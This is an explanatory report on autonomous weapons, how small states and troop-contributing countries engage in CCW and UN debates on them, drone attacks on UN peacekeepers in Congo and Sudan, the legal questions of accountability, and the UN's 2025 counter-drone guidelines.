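# Small States and UN Peacekeepers Facing Autonomous Weapons

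## Autonomous weapons, small states and the UN bodies that discuss them

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action after a person activates it. UN documents usually call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Only a few states develop them, but other states may still encounter them on their own territory, in a neighbour's hands, or where their soldiers serve as UN peacekeepers. For more than a decade, diplomats have discussed what rules should apply.

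Many of the states that do not make autonomous weapons are small. Diplomats have no agreed definition of a small state. Here, size refers to military and diplomatic weight rather than area, so the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the largest countries in Africa, counts as small. Singapore, a city with a well-equipped army, is harder to classify.

### Who chooses the target, and when

Since setting out its position in May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, has defined autonomous weapon systems as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". Many states share this definition.

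The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how an autonomous weapon strikes a target. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, movement, sound or radar signals. The weapon compares these readings with a "target profile", a general description such as the outline or infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes when they match. The user therefore knows what kind of thing the weapon is meant to hit, and within what area and period, but not which particular thing it will hit, or exactly when and where.

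A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to meet this definition of autonomy. A landmine meets it, and the ICRC calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. Steering itself to a place or locking on to a target that a person has already picked does not make a weapon autonomous in this sense, though both functions look sophisticated.

The simplest way to sort real weapons is to ask what a person decides about the target, and when.

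| Weapon | What a person decides, and when | Autonomous by the ICRC's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted drone | The exact target, moments before the strike | No |
| Piloted drone with automatic lock-on | The exact target; software steers the final approach | No |
| Loitering munition under operator control | The exact target, while the munition circles | No |
| Loitering munition that attacks on its own sensor readings | The type of target and the area, before or at launch | Yes |
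| Air-defence gun in automatic mode | The type of target, at activation; a supervisor can usually cancel | Yes |
| Landmine | The place, possibly years before the explosion | Yes |

A piloted drone is an uncrewed aircraft that a person steers and aims from a distance. It may be very cheap, and it may drop a grenade or crash into its target, but a person chooses the target. A loitering munition waits over an area and then dives into a target. It occupies two rows of the table because the name describes how the weapon flies, not who chooses the target. Some loitering munitions home in on enemy radars without an operator's approval. Others send video to an operator who chooses the target, and a single model may offer both modes. Identifying the model from the wreckage therefore does not establish whether a strike was autonomous. Investigators also need to know which mode the crew used, and usually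 only the crew and its commanders know that.

The difference between the second row and the fourth is small. Suppose an operator marks a truck on a screen, jamming cuts the radio link, and the software completes the dive. A person chose that truck. But if the software loses the truck and locks onto a similar one nearby, the software has in effect chosen the target, although the operator did nothing different.

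States have been drafting their own definition in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), which diplomats in Geneva revised over several years. It covers a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand. The word "can" may matter a good deal, because read literally it covers a munition with an autonomous mode even if the crew never turns that mode on. Assessing a particular attack, by contrast, requires knowing what the crew actually did. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) called the group's latest definition "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it.

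### Makers, buyers and troop contributors

A non-producing state does not develop autonomous weapons itself, but it may own some. Alexander Kmentt, Austria's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, told a meeting of Asian and Pacific governments in April 2026 that only a few countries are developing the technology but everyone will face the consequences, because makers will sell these weapons at fairly low prices and they will spread easily (Kmentt 2026, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*). The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) gives the same warning about the weapons spreading to armed groups and criminal organisations.

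Autonomous weapons appeal to small militaries because they can give an army without an air force some of the reach of one. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, must check whether any weapon they acquire would break international law in some or all circumstances. The ICRC argues that a reviewer can only do this for an autonomous weapon whose behaviour the reviewer can understand and predict, and that the state must review the weapon again if its way of selecting targets changes, for instance through machine learning. Unlike a state that designed the software and can inspect it, a buyer depends on what the manufacturer is willing to disclose, and I expect small customers would be in a weak position to insist on more.

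Countries that provide soldiers to UN missions, known as troop contributors, choose neither the war nor the weapons that the fighting parties use. International law protects peacekeepers as civilians as long as they take no direct part in the fighting. But a sensor that matches the outline of an armoured personnel carrier has no obvious way to detect that the vehicle belongs to a UN contingent, the body of troops from one country. The ICRC raises a related difficulty about objects that become lawful targets only because of how someone is using them. Their status depends on context, which a general target profile captures badly. With a UN vehicle the problem is reversed, because it may look like a target when it is not one.

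A single country can hold all these roles because they follow from separate decisions. A government with no drone industry may buy loitering munitions for a disputed border and, in the same year, contribute a battalion to a UN mission. It may want few limits on a cheap weapon it buys, even though contributing troops gives it reason to want strict ones.

### Consensus in Geneva, votes in New York

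Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly in two forums. The older is the 1980 *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each party decides which protocols to accept, so a new protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that joined it.

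The parties agreed in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts on the subject (CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, 2017). The group's most recent mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and the parties required it to work and to adopt its report by consensus (CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, *Final report*, 2025). Consensus means that no party formally objects, so a party can let a text it dislikes pass, but a single objection can stop it.

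Defenders of the consensus rule usually argue that it keeps the major military powers involved. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, accept that it has drawn in a wide range of states, including militarily significant ones, but add that it has made substantive progress difficult. Critics argue that it works as a veto. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, describes how Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the November 2024 meeting only if the parties restricted observers' participation, so the whole meeting was held informally. In November 2026 the convention's review conference again ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

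The rule formally gives Sierra Leone the same power to block as the United States, but a small state that stood alone would probably come under pressure that a major power can ignore, so its ability to block is weaker in practice.

It does not help states outside the treaty, and many small states are outside it. The convention had 128 parties in November 2026, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' membership list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, includes two parties that are not UN member states, the Holy See and Palestine. So 126 of the UN's 193 members are parties and 67 are not. Of those 67, Egypt, Nigeria, Sudan and Viet Nam signed the treaty but never ratified it, and the other 63 did not sign.

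Many of the states this report covers have not joined the treaty. Nauru is the only party among the twelve Pacific island members of the UN, and nine of the fourteen independent states in the Caribbean Community are not parties. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Central African Republic and South Sudan, which have hosted some of the UN's largest missions, have not joined either. Nepal, Rwanda, Ghana, Ethiopia and Indonesia, which have sent soldiers to such missions, are also outside the treaty.

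States outside the convention may attend its meetings as observers, but few do, and some parties stay away too. The parties' final report lists 85 of the 128 parties as taking part in the annual meeting of November 2025, along with six non-parties, including Vanuatu and Egypt, which is a signatory. None of the five Caribbean Community states that belong to the convention attended. That meeting lasted a day and dealt only with procedure, so it is a rough guide to attendance at other meetings. Still, keeping a specialist in Geneva costs money, and a small foreign ministry has many other meetings to cover.

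Membership is not a barrier in the General Assembly in New York, where all 193 UN member states have one vote each. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on draft resolutions before the full Assembly does. In 2023 Austria and ten other states, including Costa Rica, Sierra Leone and Sri Lanka, put forward the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. The Assembly adopted it and later resolutions on the subject by large majorities. Kmentt argues that this work "democratizes" the debate, because it brings in states that are not parties to the convention or lack the capacity to follow the talks in Geneva.

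However, these resolutions are recommendations, so a state that ignores one breaks no law. The Assembly can still organise discussions. Its 2023 resolution had the Secretary-General collect governments' views, and its 2024 resolution set up informal consultations open to all members. The Assembly can also adopt the text of a treaty by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty, but a treaty binds only the states that join it.

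A recorded vote also shows each government's position. Ebo and Prizeman point out, in discussing another Geneva body, that consensus lets several states hide behind the one delegation that objects.

### A ban for some weapons and limits for the rest

Most proposals for new rules would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict all the others, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. The approach does not specify which weapons to ban, and much of the disagreement is about that.

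The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon. The first is any weapon whose functioning and effects its user cannot understand, predict and explain, which the ICRC thinks is likely to include weapons that incorporate machine learning and some swarms. The second is any autonomous weapon designed or used to target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal under strict conditions. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars or warships, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Rules would limit how long a weapon operates, over how large an area, and how many attacks it can make. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. Where that is not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

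The expert group's draft neither bans targeting people nor limits targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC (2026) was still asking states to add both rules in its working paper for the group's last session. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) likewise complained in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* that states had not dealt with weapons aimed at people. A government can therefore declare its support for "the two-tier approach" without saying whether autonomous weapons may target soldiers.

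Some states doubt that new rules are needed, since existing law already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians. The ICRC agrees that a rigorous legal review should already lead to many of the limits it proposes, but argues that states disagree about what existing law requires of autonomous weapons, and that explicit rules would settle the matter for makers and users. The ICRC's position seems to me the stronger one for small buyers, because they have the least capacity to work out the limits themselves. But the limits may also leave these buyers with less useful weapons, since a weapon they can use only against warships and radars, far from any civilian, is of little help against an enemy that drives pickup trucks.

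### How one would know that a norm has changed

A norm is a shared standard of conduct that states feel bound by, whether or not it is law. Small states cannot force anyone to give up a weapon, so their main influence is through shaping norms. They can easily claim this influence but have difficulty demonstrating it.

The easiest evidence to gather is a change in a government's position. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that have expressed support for a binding instrument, but many of them had no plans to own autonomous weapons and gave up nothing by expressing support. A government's move from abstaining to voting in favour is stronger evidence, especially if that government is buying or building the weapons.

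Changes to the text are easier to trace because successive drafts can be compared. If a phrase appears first in a declaration by a group of small states and later in the expert group's draft, that is some evidence of their influence. The evidence is weaker if the ICRC or a large state was proposing the same words at the time, as will often be the case. It also matters what negotiators removed from the phrase, since under consensus the surviving wording is whatever the most reluctant party would accept.

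Military conduct is the best evidence of a norm, but also the scarcest. Examples would include a military cancelling a purchase, adding a human supervisor, or keeping a weapon out of towns, and citing the standard as its reason. The stated reason is essential because militaries may also limit these weapons on practical grounds. According to the ICRC, armed forces already use most autonomous weapons against targets such as incoming missiles and radars, in places without civilians, and nearly always with an operator who can intervene. They adopted these practices without a treaty on autonomous weapons, possibly just because the technology was unreliable elsewhere. The ICRC also sees these practices loosening as militaries seek offensive uses and a wider range of targets. Restraint that lasted as the technology improved would be much better evidence of a norm than restraint has been so far.

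## Drone attacks on UN peacekeepers in Congo and Sudan, 2024 to 2026

The clearest cases of drone attacks on UN peacekeepers are a February 2024 attack on UN personnel at Kimoka, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, and a December 2025 attack that killed six Bangladeshi soldiers at Kadugli, in Sudan. There is no public evidence that the drones in either attack chose their own targets. The attacks are still relevant to the debate about autonomous weapons because they show how much harm a few drones can do to a UN mission and how hard it is to find out who sent them.

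### Kimoka, February 2024

In early 2024 M23, a rebel group backed by Rwanda, was fighting the Congolese army in the hills west of Goma, the main city of eastern Congo. The UN mission in Congo, MONUSCO, was operating in the same hills. MONUSCO (2024) reported that on 2 February suspected M23 fighters shot at a UN helicopter on a medical flight near Karuba and wounded two peacekeepers, one of them seriously. On 10 February attackers set fire to several UN vehicles in the capital, Kinshasa, according to MONUSCO.

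Two days later, someone launched eight modified commercial drones from about 3.5 kilometres away, and six detonated. The UN calls this the first confirmed drone attack on its personnel.

The evidence about the drones is firmer than the evidence about who launched them or what harm they did. M23 is the obvious suspect, given the fighting and the helicopter incident ten days earlier, but that is an inference from time and place, and other armed groups were active around Goma that month.

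Nothing known about the drones points to autonomous targeting. A person either steers an ordinary commercial drone by watching its camera feed or enters the coordinates it flies to. Either method would work at 3.5 kilometres, and in both cases a person picks the target. An attacker who wants to hit a fixed UN position also has little use for software that searches for targets. If any of the drones locked on automatically in the last few seconds, a person would still have chosen the target.

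Drones have since been used at longer range in this war. Africanews' *Drone attack targets DRC's strategic Kisangani airport* (2026) describes two attacks on an airport hundreds of kilometres from Goma, neither of which targeted the UN. M23 claimed the first and said it had destroyed a command centre for military drones. Officials said defenders shot down four drones in the second, the last as a civilian aircraft was preparing to land.

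### Kadugli, December 2025

The UN Interim Security Force for Abyei (UNISFA) has nearly 4,000 soldiers and police. The Security Council set it up in 2011 to keep the peace in Abyei, an oil-rich area that Sudan and South Sudan both claim. It also supports the Joint Border Verification and Monitoring Mechanism, which checks that armed forces stay out of a demilitarised strip along the two countries' border. The mechanism had its headquarters and logistics base in Kadugli, the capital of Sudan's South Kordofan state.

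By late 2025 Kadugli was under siege. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the Sudanese army since April 2023, had joined with a faction of the rebel Sudan People's Liberation Movement-North (SPLM-N) to try to capture the town. In November a UN official told the Security Council that conditions at the base had become "simply untenable", partly because RSF drone strikes on the army were disrupting the mission's flights.

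Sudan Tribune's *Six UN peacekeepers killed in drone attack in Sudan's Kadugli* (2025) cites a mission source as saying that three drones hit the logistics camp and a fuel station on Saturday 13 December. The attack killed six peacekeepers, all Bangladeshi. The UN first counted eight wounded (UNISFA, *Statement of the Secretary-General on the drone attacks*) and raised the count to nine by the following Monday. Secretary-General António Guterres also gave nine in his May 2026 report to the Security Council (United Nations, *Situation in Abyei*).

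Accounts differ on who carried out the drone attack that killed Bangladeshi peacekeepers in Sudan. Sudan's government held the RSF fully responsible, and the RSF called the accusation "lies". According to Dabanga's *Drone attack kills Bangladeshi UN peacekeepers in Sudan*, the army and the RSF each accused the other. Sudan Tribune reported that Bangladesh's army blamed "separatist armed groups", a phrase that may fit the SPLM-N better than the RSF. Two days after the strike, the UN's deputy spokesperson said it was unclear who had carried it out, according to UNISFA's *Six peacekeepers laid to rest following deadly drone attack in Sudan*. Guterres's report in May described the RSF's growing use of drones as a persistent risk to the base but did not attribute the attack.

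The case against the RSF is therefore plausible but circumstantial. The group had long-range drones and was using them in the area. It and its ally also stood to gain because, as some of Sudan Tribune's sources said at the time, a UN withdrawal might open the way for an advance on the town. No inquiry has published a finding. Dabanga's *UN Human Rights Council urged to widen Sudan arms embargo* reported that the chair of the UN's fact-finding mission on Sudan told the Council in September 2026 that the mission was still investigating attacks on Kadugli.

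The evidence on autonomy is even more limited, but it suggests that people were in control. Reuters' *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes* (2026) covers the fact-finding mission's report that up to 2,000 Colombian contractors helped operate and maintain the RSF's drones and other weapons. That finding is about the whole war, and the drones at Kadugli may not have belonged to the RSF. But a long-range drone can hit a fixed base just by flying to coordinates its crew entered before launch, and the UN base had been in the same place for nearly thirteen years. Investigators have published no record of how the crew used the drones.

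### The border monitors leave

The mission at first reinforced the base, and its commander visited on the Monday after the attack. By Thursday the mission had decided to leave, saying the situation had "disabled the capacity for the UN to function in the area", according to Radio Tamazuj's *UN peacekeepers evacuate base in Kadugli after deadly attack*. UNISFA (2025) confirmed on 24 December that it had completed the evacuation, and the South Kordofan authorities took over security at the compound.

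The mechanism's last two border sites, Tishwin and Abu Qussa/Wunkur, closed in early February and early March 2026, leaving it with no physical presence in the border zone for the first time since its creation.

Drones were only part of the cause. The RSF had captured the Heglig oilfield on 8 December, five days before the Kadugli attack, and armed groups then controlled the demilitarised zone that the monitors were supposed to watch. At Abu Qussa/Wunkur the immediate danger was fighting between South Sudan's army and an opposition force, and stray fire hit the site. Guterres cited drones as a reason for closing both sites, but Abu Qussa/Wunkur might well have closed without them. The Kadugli attack seems to have ended a monitoring operation that was already failing, and to have made it much harder to restart.

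It also left no observers to monitor the demilitarised zone that Sudan and South Sudan accepted in 2011. Guterres warned that without monitoring and security guarantees, the arrangement risked becoming "an instrument without operational meaning". A UN working group is considering alternatives. The UN's own drones and satellite images could replace some of the monitors' observations, but Jean-Pierre Lacroix, the head of UN peacekeeping, told the Security Council in April 2026 that "technology alone is not a solution", according to Mishra's *UN peacekeeping missions under strain as funding cuts and new threats grow*.

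### Strikes inside Abyei, and the mission in Lebanon

On 19 October 2026, ten months after the Kadugli attack, drones struck Amiet market, Abyei's main trading centre, and nearby Todach, where UNISFA's commander had met community leaders earlier in the year. Lacroix called the attacks the first of their kind in Abyei and asked for stronger protection for peacekeepers against aerial threats, according to Global Issues' *Abyei* (2026).

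The death toll is disputed. Xinhua's *UN condemns drone strikes in Sudan* (2026) reports that the UN counted at least 28 dead the next day. By early November the UN's count was at least 30, and peacekeepers were still checking whether that was too low. allAfrica's *'Many Still Missing' As Abyei Market Drone Strike Toll Rises* (2026) reports that local officials had counted 153 dead within two days, with many people still missing. The market is a transit point for people fleeing Sudan, so probably nobody had a reliable list of who was there. Guang Cong, the UN envoy for the Horn of Africa, urged a prompt and independent investigation. The UN's spokesman said the drones came across the border into Abyei, which does not establish who launched them.

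In Lebanon, the trouble for the UN mission, UNIFIL, has instead come from a regular army, Israel's, whose aircraft and drones are overhead much of the time. In September 2025 the mission accused Israel of dropping four grenades from drones close to peacekeepers who were clearing a roadblock. Lacroix said in January 2026 that dangerous incidents involving Israeli forces were increasing and that several "could have had very tragic consequences", according to UN News' *Peacekeeping*. He was speaking of incidents in general, so his remark doesn't measure the drone threat.

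### How drone deaths compare with others

Six deaths in a day is a heavy loss by the standards of UN peacekeeping. Hostile acts killed nine peacekeepers worldwide from the start of 2026 to 24 August, according to the UN figure in Reuters' *Two U.N. peacekeepers from Ethiopia killed in South Sudan ambush* (2026). The last two were Ethiopian soldiers on patrol in Jonglei State, where unidentified gunmen ambushed their convoy on its way from Bor towards Pajut. The UN's spokesman said the gunmen appeared to have targeted the convoy deliberately. South Sudan's government promised an investigation, according to allAfrica's *South Sudan Vows Probe After Two Ethiopian Peacekeepers Killed in Jonglei Ambush* (2026).

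An ambush like that needs only rifles and a known road. In Abyei, clashes between communities in and around Amiet market killed 124 people on 15 September 2026, about four times the UN's count of deaths from the drone strikes there a month later.

The UN Human Rights Office counted at least 1,390 civilians killed in Sudan's war in the first half of 2026 and attributed more than 80 per cent of the casualties to drones, according to a press release carried by allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). Peacekeepers have mostly escaped drone attacks so far, probably because few of them serve where the drones are most active. If so, their low losses are weak evidence of how well they could withstand drones. The October strikes put the same weapons within reach of UNISFA's main area of deployment.

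### Fewer troops, less money

The attacks came as UN missions were already shrinking. As of April 2026, member states owed UNISFA $177.6 million, more than half of its $309.1 million annual budget, and owed peacekeeping as a whole about $3.5 billion. UNISFA was cutting its spending by 15 per cent and its troops and civilian staff by 8 to 10 per cent. The posts it lost included the head of the border mechanism. Its mine-clearance partner had halved its capacity by December 2025, the month of the Kadugli attack. Lacroix told the Council that closed bases and reduced air support were "creating blind spots" across several missions.

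Troop contributors carry some of this cost themselves, because they bring their own major equipment to a mission and the UN reimburses them later. By late April 2026, the UN had reimbursed UNISFA's contributors for equipment only up to the end of March 2025, so a country such as Bangladesh was waiting more than a year for its money. A government in that position will probably hesitate to buy a counter-drone system for its contingent.

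The Security Council is also cutting peacekeeping. In November 2026 it lowered the ceiling for soldiers in the Central African Republic by 2,046, to 12,000, and the ceiling for police by about a quarter (Xinhua, *UN Security Council extends mandate of UN peacekeeping mission in CAR*, 2026). In October it failed to renew the mission in Western Sahara after Russia vetoed an American draft and a Russian draft won only three votes (Xinhua, *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara*, 2026). UNIFIL is due to close on 31 December (Naharnet, *UN reaffirms support for force in southern Lebanon*, 2026). The Council extended UNISFA to November 2027, but it placed tougher demands on Sudan and South Sudan, and China abstained (Alwihda Info, *Abyei : l'ONU prolonge l'UNISFA et durcit les exigences*, 2026).

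These decisions had mostly to do with money and disagreements among the major powers. International peace operations, including those run by organisations other than the UN, had just under 79,000 staff at the end of 2025, the lowest number in at least 25 years. The figure comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, as reported in AFP's *Global tensions, funding crisis threaten peacekeeping missions, SIPRI warns*. Smaller missions put fewer people at risk, but those who remain have less warning of an attack and slower medical evacuation after one.

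### When attacking peacekeepers is a war crime

Guterres said that deliberate attacks on peacekeepers "may constitute war crimes". The word "may" is there because several conditions have to be met.

Peacekeepers lose their protection as civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Carrying weapons or shooting back in self-defence does not count as taking part. Judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) took that view in 2010, in a case about an attack that killed twelve African Union peacekeepers at Haskanita, in Darfur. Peacekeepers lose the protection if they join an offensive alongside one side, and in principle they regain it when they stop.

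The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to attack people or vehicles in a peacekeeping mission while they are entitled to the protection given to civilians. The attack must be part of an armed conflict, and the attacker must have meant to hit the peacekeepers and known the facts that gave them protection, such as that the camp belonged to the UN. Someone who honestly mistook a UN camp for an army barracks has not committed this crime, but may have broken a separate duty to do everything feasible to check a target before attacking it.

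The status of the victims at Kadugli is very clear, since they were logistics troops supporting border monitors. Intent is harder to prove without knowing who the attackers were. The attack looks deliberate because three drones hit a compound that the UN had used for nearly thirteen years, but the Sudanese army had positions in the same town, and a crew with the wrong coordinates could have hit the compound by mistake.

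In 2013 the Security Council authorised a special brigade within MONUSCO, the UN mission in Congo, to "neutralise" armed groups, including M23. Lawyers disagree about how this affected the mission's legal protection from attack. Some argue that the UN became a party to the conflict and that all its soldiers there became lawful targets. Others take the narrower view that only the brigade's soldiers did, or only those soldiers who were fighting at the time. The narrower view seems better, because otherwise the Council's decision would have removed protection from a cook or a medic in an unrelated contingent. But it means that the legal status of a UN position near Goma could depend on which unit held it and what that unit was doing.

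Even when an attack is clearly a crime, there may be no court to try it. Congo is a member of the International Criminal Court (ICC), so the court could consider the Kimoka attack. Sudan is not a member, and the Security Council's 2005 referral covers only Darfur, not South Kordofan, where Kadugli is. The ICC could still prosecute a suspect from a member state such as Colombia, which would matter if a foreign operator took part. Otherwise, national courts would have to try the case. In June 2026 the Council adopted a resolution to strengthen accountability for attacks on peacekeepers, amid concern that few such attacks lead to prosecutions.

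### Could an autonomous weapon recognise a peacekeeper?

If the weapon over Kadugli or on the Bor road had been choosing its own targets, it would have had to distinguish a UN soldier from a government soldier with a similar rifle and vehicle to comply with the law.

In good light, image-recognition software can probably learn to pick out UN vehicles, which are white with large black letters. But a weapon that relies on heat or radar would not detect these markings, and peacekeepers also patrol at night, when the markings are harder to see.

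Markings can also mislead. Over about six months, UNISFA recorded 51 unresolved incidents in its dealings with Sudanese and South Sudanese actors, including vehicle seizures. A fighter in a stolen white car is a lawful target, and a weapon that spared every white car would sometimes spare him. The law allows that error because it forbids attacking civilians but does not require attacking every fighter. For the same reason, the weapon would not have to judge whether a peacekeeper had joined the fighting. Its designers could program it never to attack anything marked "UN", with little military disadvantage.

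UN bases are easier to protect than patrols because they do not move, so a crew can load a map of places that the weapon must never strike. The map would need constant updating, though. The compound at Kadugli was a UN base on 20 December 2025, but state authorities were guarding it by the end of the next day.

Patrols move, but the UN could tell the warring parties where each one was going or fit its vehicles with a signal that weapons recognise. The same information would help anyone planning an ambush like the one in Jonglei. Whether sharing it makes patrols safer depends on whether mistaken or deliberate attacks are the greater danger, and the UN suspected deliberate attacks in most of the cases described here. Better recognition would not stop an attacker who wants to kill peacekeepers, and it could help one, because software that can find a UN vehicle to avoid it can also find one to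 attack it.

The ICRC's proposed limits would avoid part of the problem by keeping autonomous weapons away from places where civilians are present. Peacekeepers count as civilians, so a commander would have to rule out the area around a UN patrol in advance. The weapon would then not need to recognise anyone, as long as the commander knew the patrol was there.

### Who would answer for an error?

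Prosecutors have to find the person who aimed a drone at a UN camp and prove what they intended. But if an autonomous weapon mistakes a UN carrier for an army one, there may be nobody whose intention fits the crime, because the operator meant to hit the army and software has no intentions in the legal sense.

A commander who knew that the weapon could not distinguish peacekeepers from its intended targets, and launched it where UN patrols were common, is a harder case. Many people would call that reckless, but the ICC has generally required more than recklessness: the accused must have meant the result or been virtually certain that it would follow. The presence of one patrol on a long road probably would not make a strike on it virtually certain. The rule that holds commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes does not help much either, because it applies only if a subordinate committed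 a crime.

States are easier to hold responsible, at least in principle. A state answers for what its armed forces do in war, and it may owe compensation for an unlawful strike whether or not any individual is guilty. Peacekeepers in these wars are exposed to both state forces and armed groups. The rule would cover a strike by the Sudanese army, but it would not cover one by the RSF or M23 in the same way, since neither is a state. A government that supplied the weapon would usually be liable only if it knew about the unlawful use.

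An autonomous weapon could leave better evidence of a mistake than a human pilot does, if it stored its sensor readings and the reason for each attack. But the attacker would normally hold that record, and a weapon that dives into its target destroys any data it has not transmitted. People very probably controlled the drones used at Kadugli, yet almost a year later the UN has not named the force that launched them.

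## The UN's 2025 guidelines for defending missions against drones

When attackers sent drones against the UN position at Kimoka in February 2024, the UN had a doctrine for flying its own drones but no common method for stopping anyone else's. According to France's *Counter Drone/UAS Systems* (2025), a proposal to other troop contributors, the Office of Military Affairs at UN headquarters then started a working group to write one. The UN's technology centre sent experts to a workshop on the text at the Swiss army's command for missions abroad, in Stans, according to Caputo's *Improving Operational Effectiveness with Counter-UAS Guidelines*.

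The UN's Departments of Peace Operations and Operational Support jointly issued the guidelines in June 2025, effective 1 July. Headquarters had also sent missions interim directives telling them to look for gaps in their defences and plan for specific threats, according to the UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of the recommendations of the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations* (2025).

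### Four classes and seven scenarios

The guidelines divide drones into four classes, the first three by size. Class I, the smallest, covers the micro, mini and small aircraft that armed groups can buy in shops and modify. NATO also uses Classes I to III and divides them at take-off weights of 150 and 600 kilograms. Class IV covers fully autonomous aircraft, which no person controls in flight.

Defenders have a practical reason to classify autonomous aircraft separately. Much counter-drone equipment works by detecting or interrupting the radio traffic between a drone and its pilot, so it does not work against a drone without a pilot. The UN thinks peacekeepers are unlikely to meet many Class IV aircraft, and its planning concentrates on Class I.

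However, the scheme classifies drones by both size and autonomy, so a five-kilogram drone that picks its own targets belongs in Class I by weight and in Class IV by behaviour. A sentry cannot tell from a small quadcopter's shape whether it picks its own targets, and the right countermeasure may depend on that.

The guidelines also set out seven threat scenarios, and the UN rates each one for likelihood and harm. The UN Secretariat's *Counter Unmanned Aerial System (C-UAS) Equipment* (2025), a study for talks on what equipment the UN should pay for, gives an idea of the range. It reports that hostile groups use drones to gather intelligence, carry out direct and indirect attacks, smuggle goods, disrupt air operations and spread propaganda.

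Rating likelihood and harm separately makes sense because common flights are often harmless and deadly ones are rare. The scenarios are connected, however. A drone that films a camp hurts nobody that day, but a mortar crew may use the footage to find where the soldiers sleep. An unarmed drone over a runway may do no damage and still stop a helicopter from collecting the wounded.

The UN settled its ratings before the December 2025 drone attack at Kadugli, which killed six soldiers. The UN Department of Peace Operations' *8th Progress Report* (2026) lists thirteen peacekeepers killed by hostile acts in 2025, so this one attack caused nearly half of those deaths. A single attack is a poor basis for inferring a trend, but a low rating for the likelihood of a deadly strike on a UN base would now be hard to defend.

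### From detection to mitigation

The UN's method is to detect, track and identify a drone, and then "mitigate" it, which means stopping it or limiting what it can do.

Four types of sensor can detect a drone. Radar detects reflected radio waves, but only specialised sets can pick up something as small as a quadcopter. Radio-frequency sensors pick up signals between the drone and its operator, and can help to locate both. Acoustic sensors detect the noise of the motors. Cameras, including thermal ones, provide an image of the drone, but rain, snow and fog degrade it. Forecast International's *The Pentagon's New C-UAS Handbook* (2026) describes American guidance from July 2026 that no single detection method is enough, and the UN Secretariat also recommends combining sensors.

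Tracking means following the drone in real time, partly to judge its next move. Identification is harder. The Secretariat wants equipment that can detect whether a drone carries a payload and, preferably, whether it is friendly. France proposed sorting drones into friend, neutral, unknown, suspect and hostile. Many drones over a UN camp would probably stay "unknown", because an aid agency, a journalist and an armed group may all fly the same commercial model. Under the guidelines, peacekeepers need visual confirmation before they treat a drone as hostile.

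The Secretariat divides mitigation into "soft-kill" methods, which disable a drone without destroying it, and "hard-kill" methods, which destroy or catch it. Soft-kill methods include jamming the radio link, jamming or faking satellite-navigation signals, and taking over the drone's controls. Hard-kill methods include guns, missiles, nets, lasers and drones that ram other drones.

Either approach can hurt bystanders. Bullets that miss can land on people, as can a damaged drone still carrying its explosive. People often live near UN bases. In the Central African Republic, some 11,000 people who had fled Sudan's war gathered near one. The Secretariat therefore prefers that even hard-kill systems avoid destructive force. It also wants jammers to avoid the frequencies that the host country uses for mobile phones, television and navigation, as well as those used by the UN's own radios. Such a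 jammer is harder to buy than one that blocks every frequency.

### Defences that need a radio link

The Secretariat's study explains which of these methods depend on a radio link, and the table below shows how they would work against a drone that flies without one.

| Method | What it relies on | Against a drone with no radio link |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-frequency sensor | Signals from the drone or its operator | Detects nothing if both are silent |
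| Radar | Reflections from the airframe | Still works |
| Acoustic sensor | Motor noise | Still works, at short range |
| Cameras | Visible light or heat | Still work, less well in bad weather |
| Radio jamming | The control link | No effect |
| Satellite-navigation jamming or faking | The drone's use of satellite positioning | Fails if the drone can navigate another way |
| Taking over the controls | A known commercial control system | Little or no effect |
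| Guns, nets, interceptor drones, lasers | Reaching and hitting the drone | Still work |

If a drone has no radio link to a pilot, the mission also loses its chance of finding the operator. When a radio-frequency sensor locates a pilot two kilometres away, the mission can warn the local police, send a patrol or at least keep a record for investigators. The person who launched an autonomous drone may have left long before it arrives. The UN already struggles to establish who sends piloted drones, as the aftermath of Kadugli shows.

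This problem most affects portable jammers, which a contingent with little money would probably buy first. France suggested models that cost $5,000 to $50,000 each, have a range of three kilometres and can be carried by one person. A pump-action shotgun, which France priced at $1,500, works whether or not the drone has a radio link, but only at very close range.

### How rare are autonomous drones?

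The UN judged that peacekeepers will seldom meet fully autonomous drones. Taken literally, that judgement has held up, since no published evidence shows a drone choosing its own target and attacking a UN mission.

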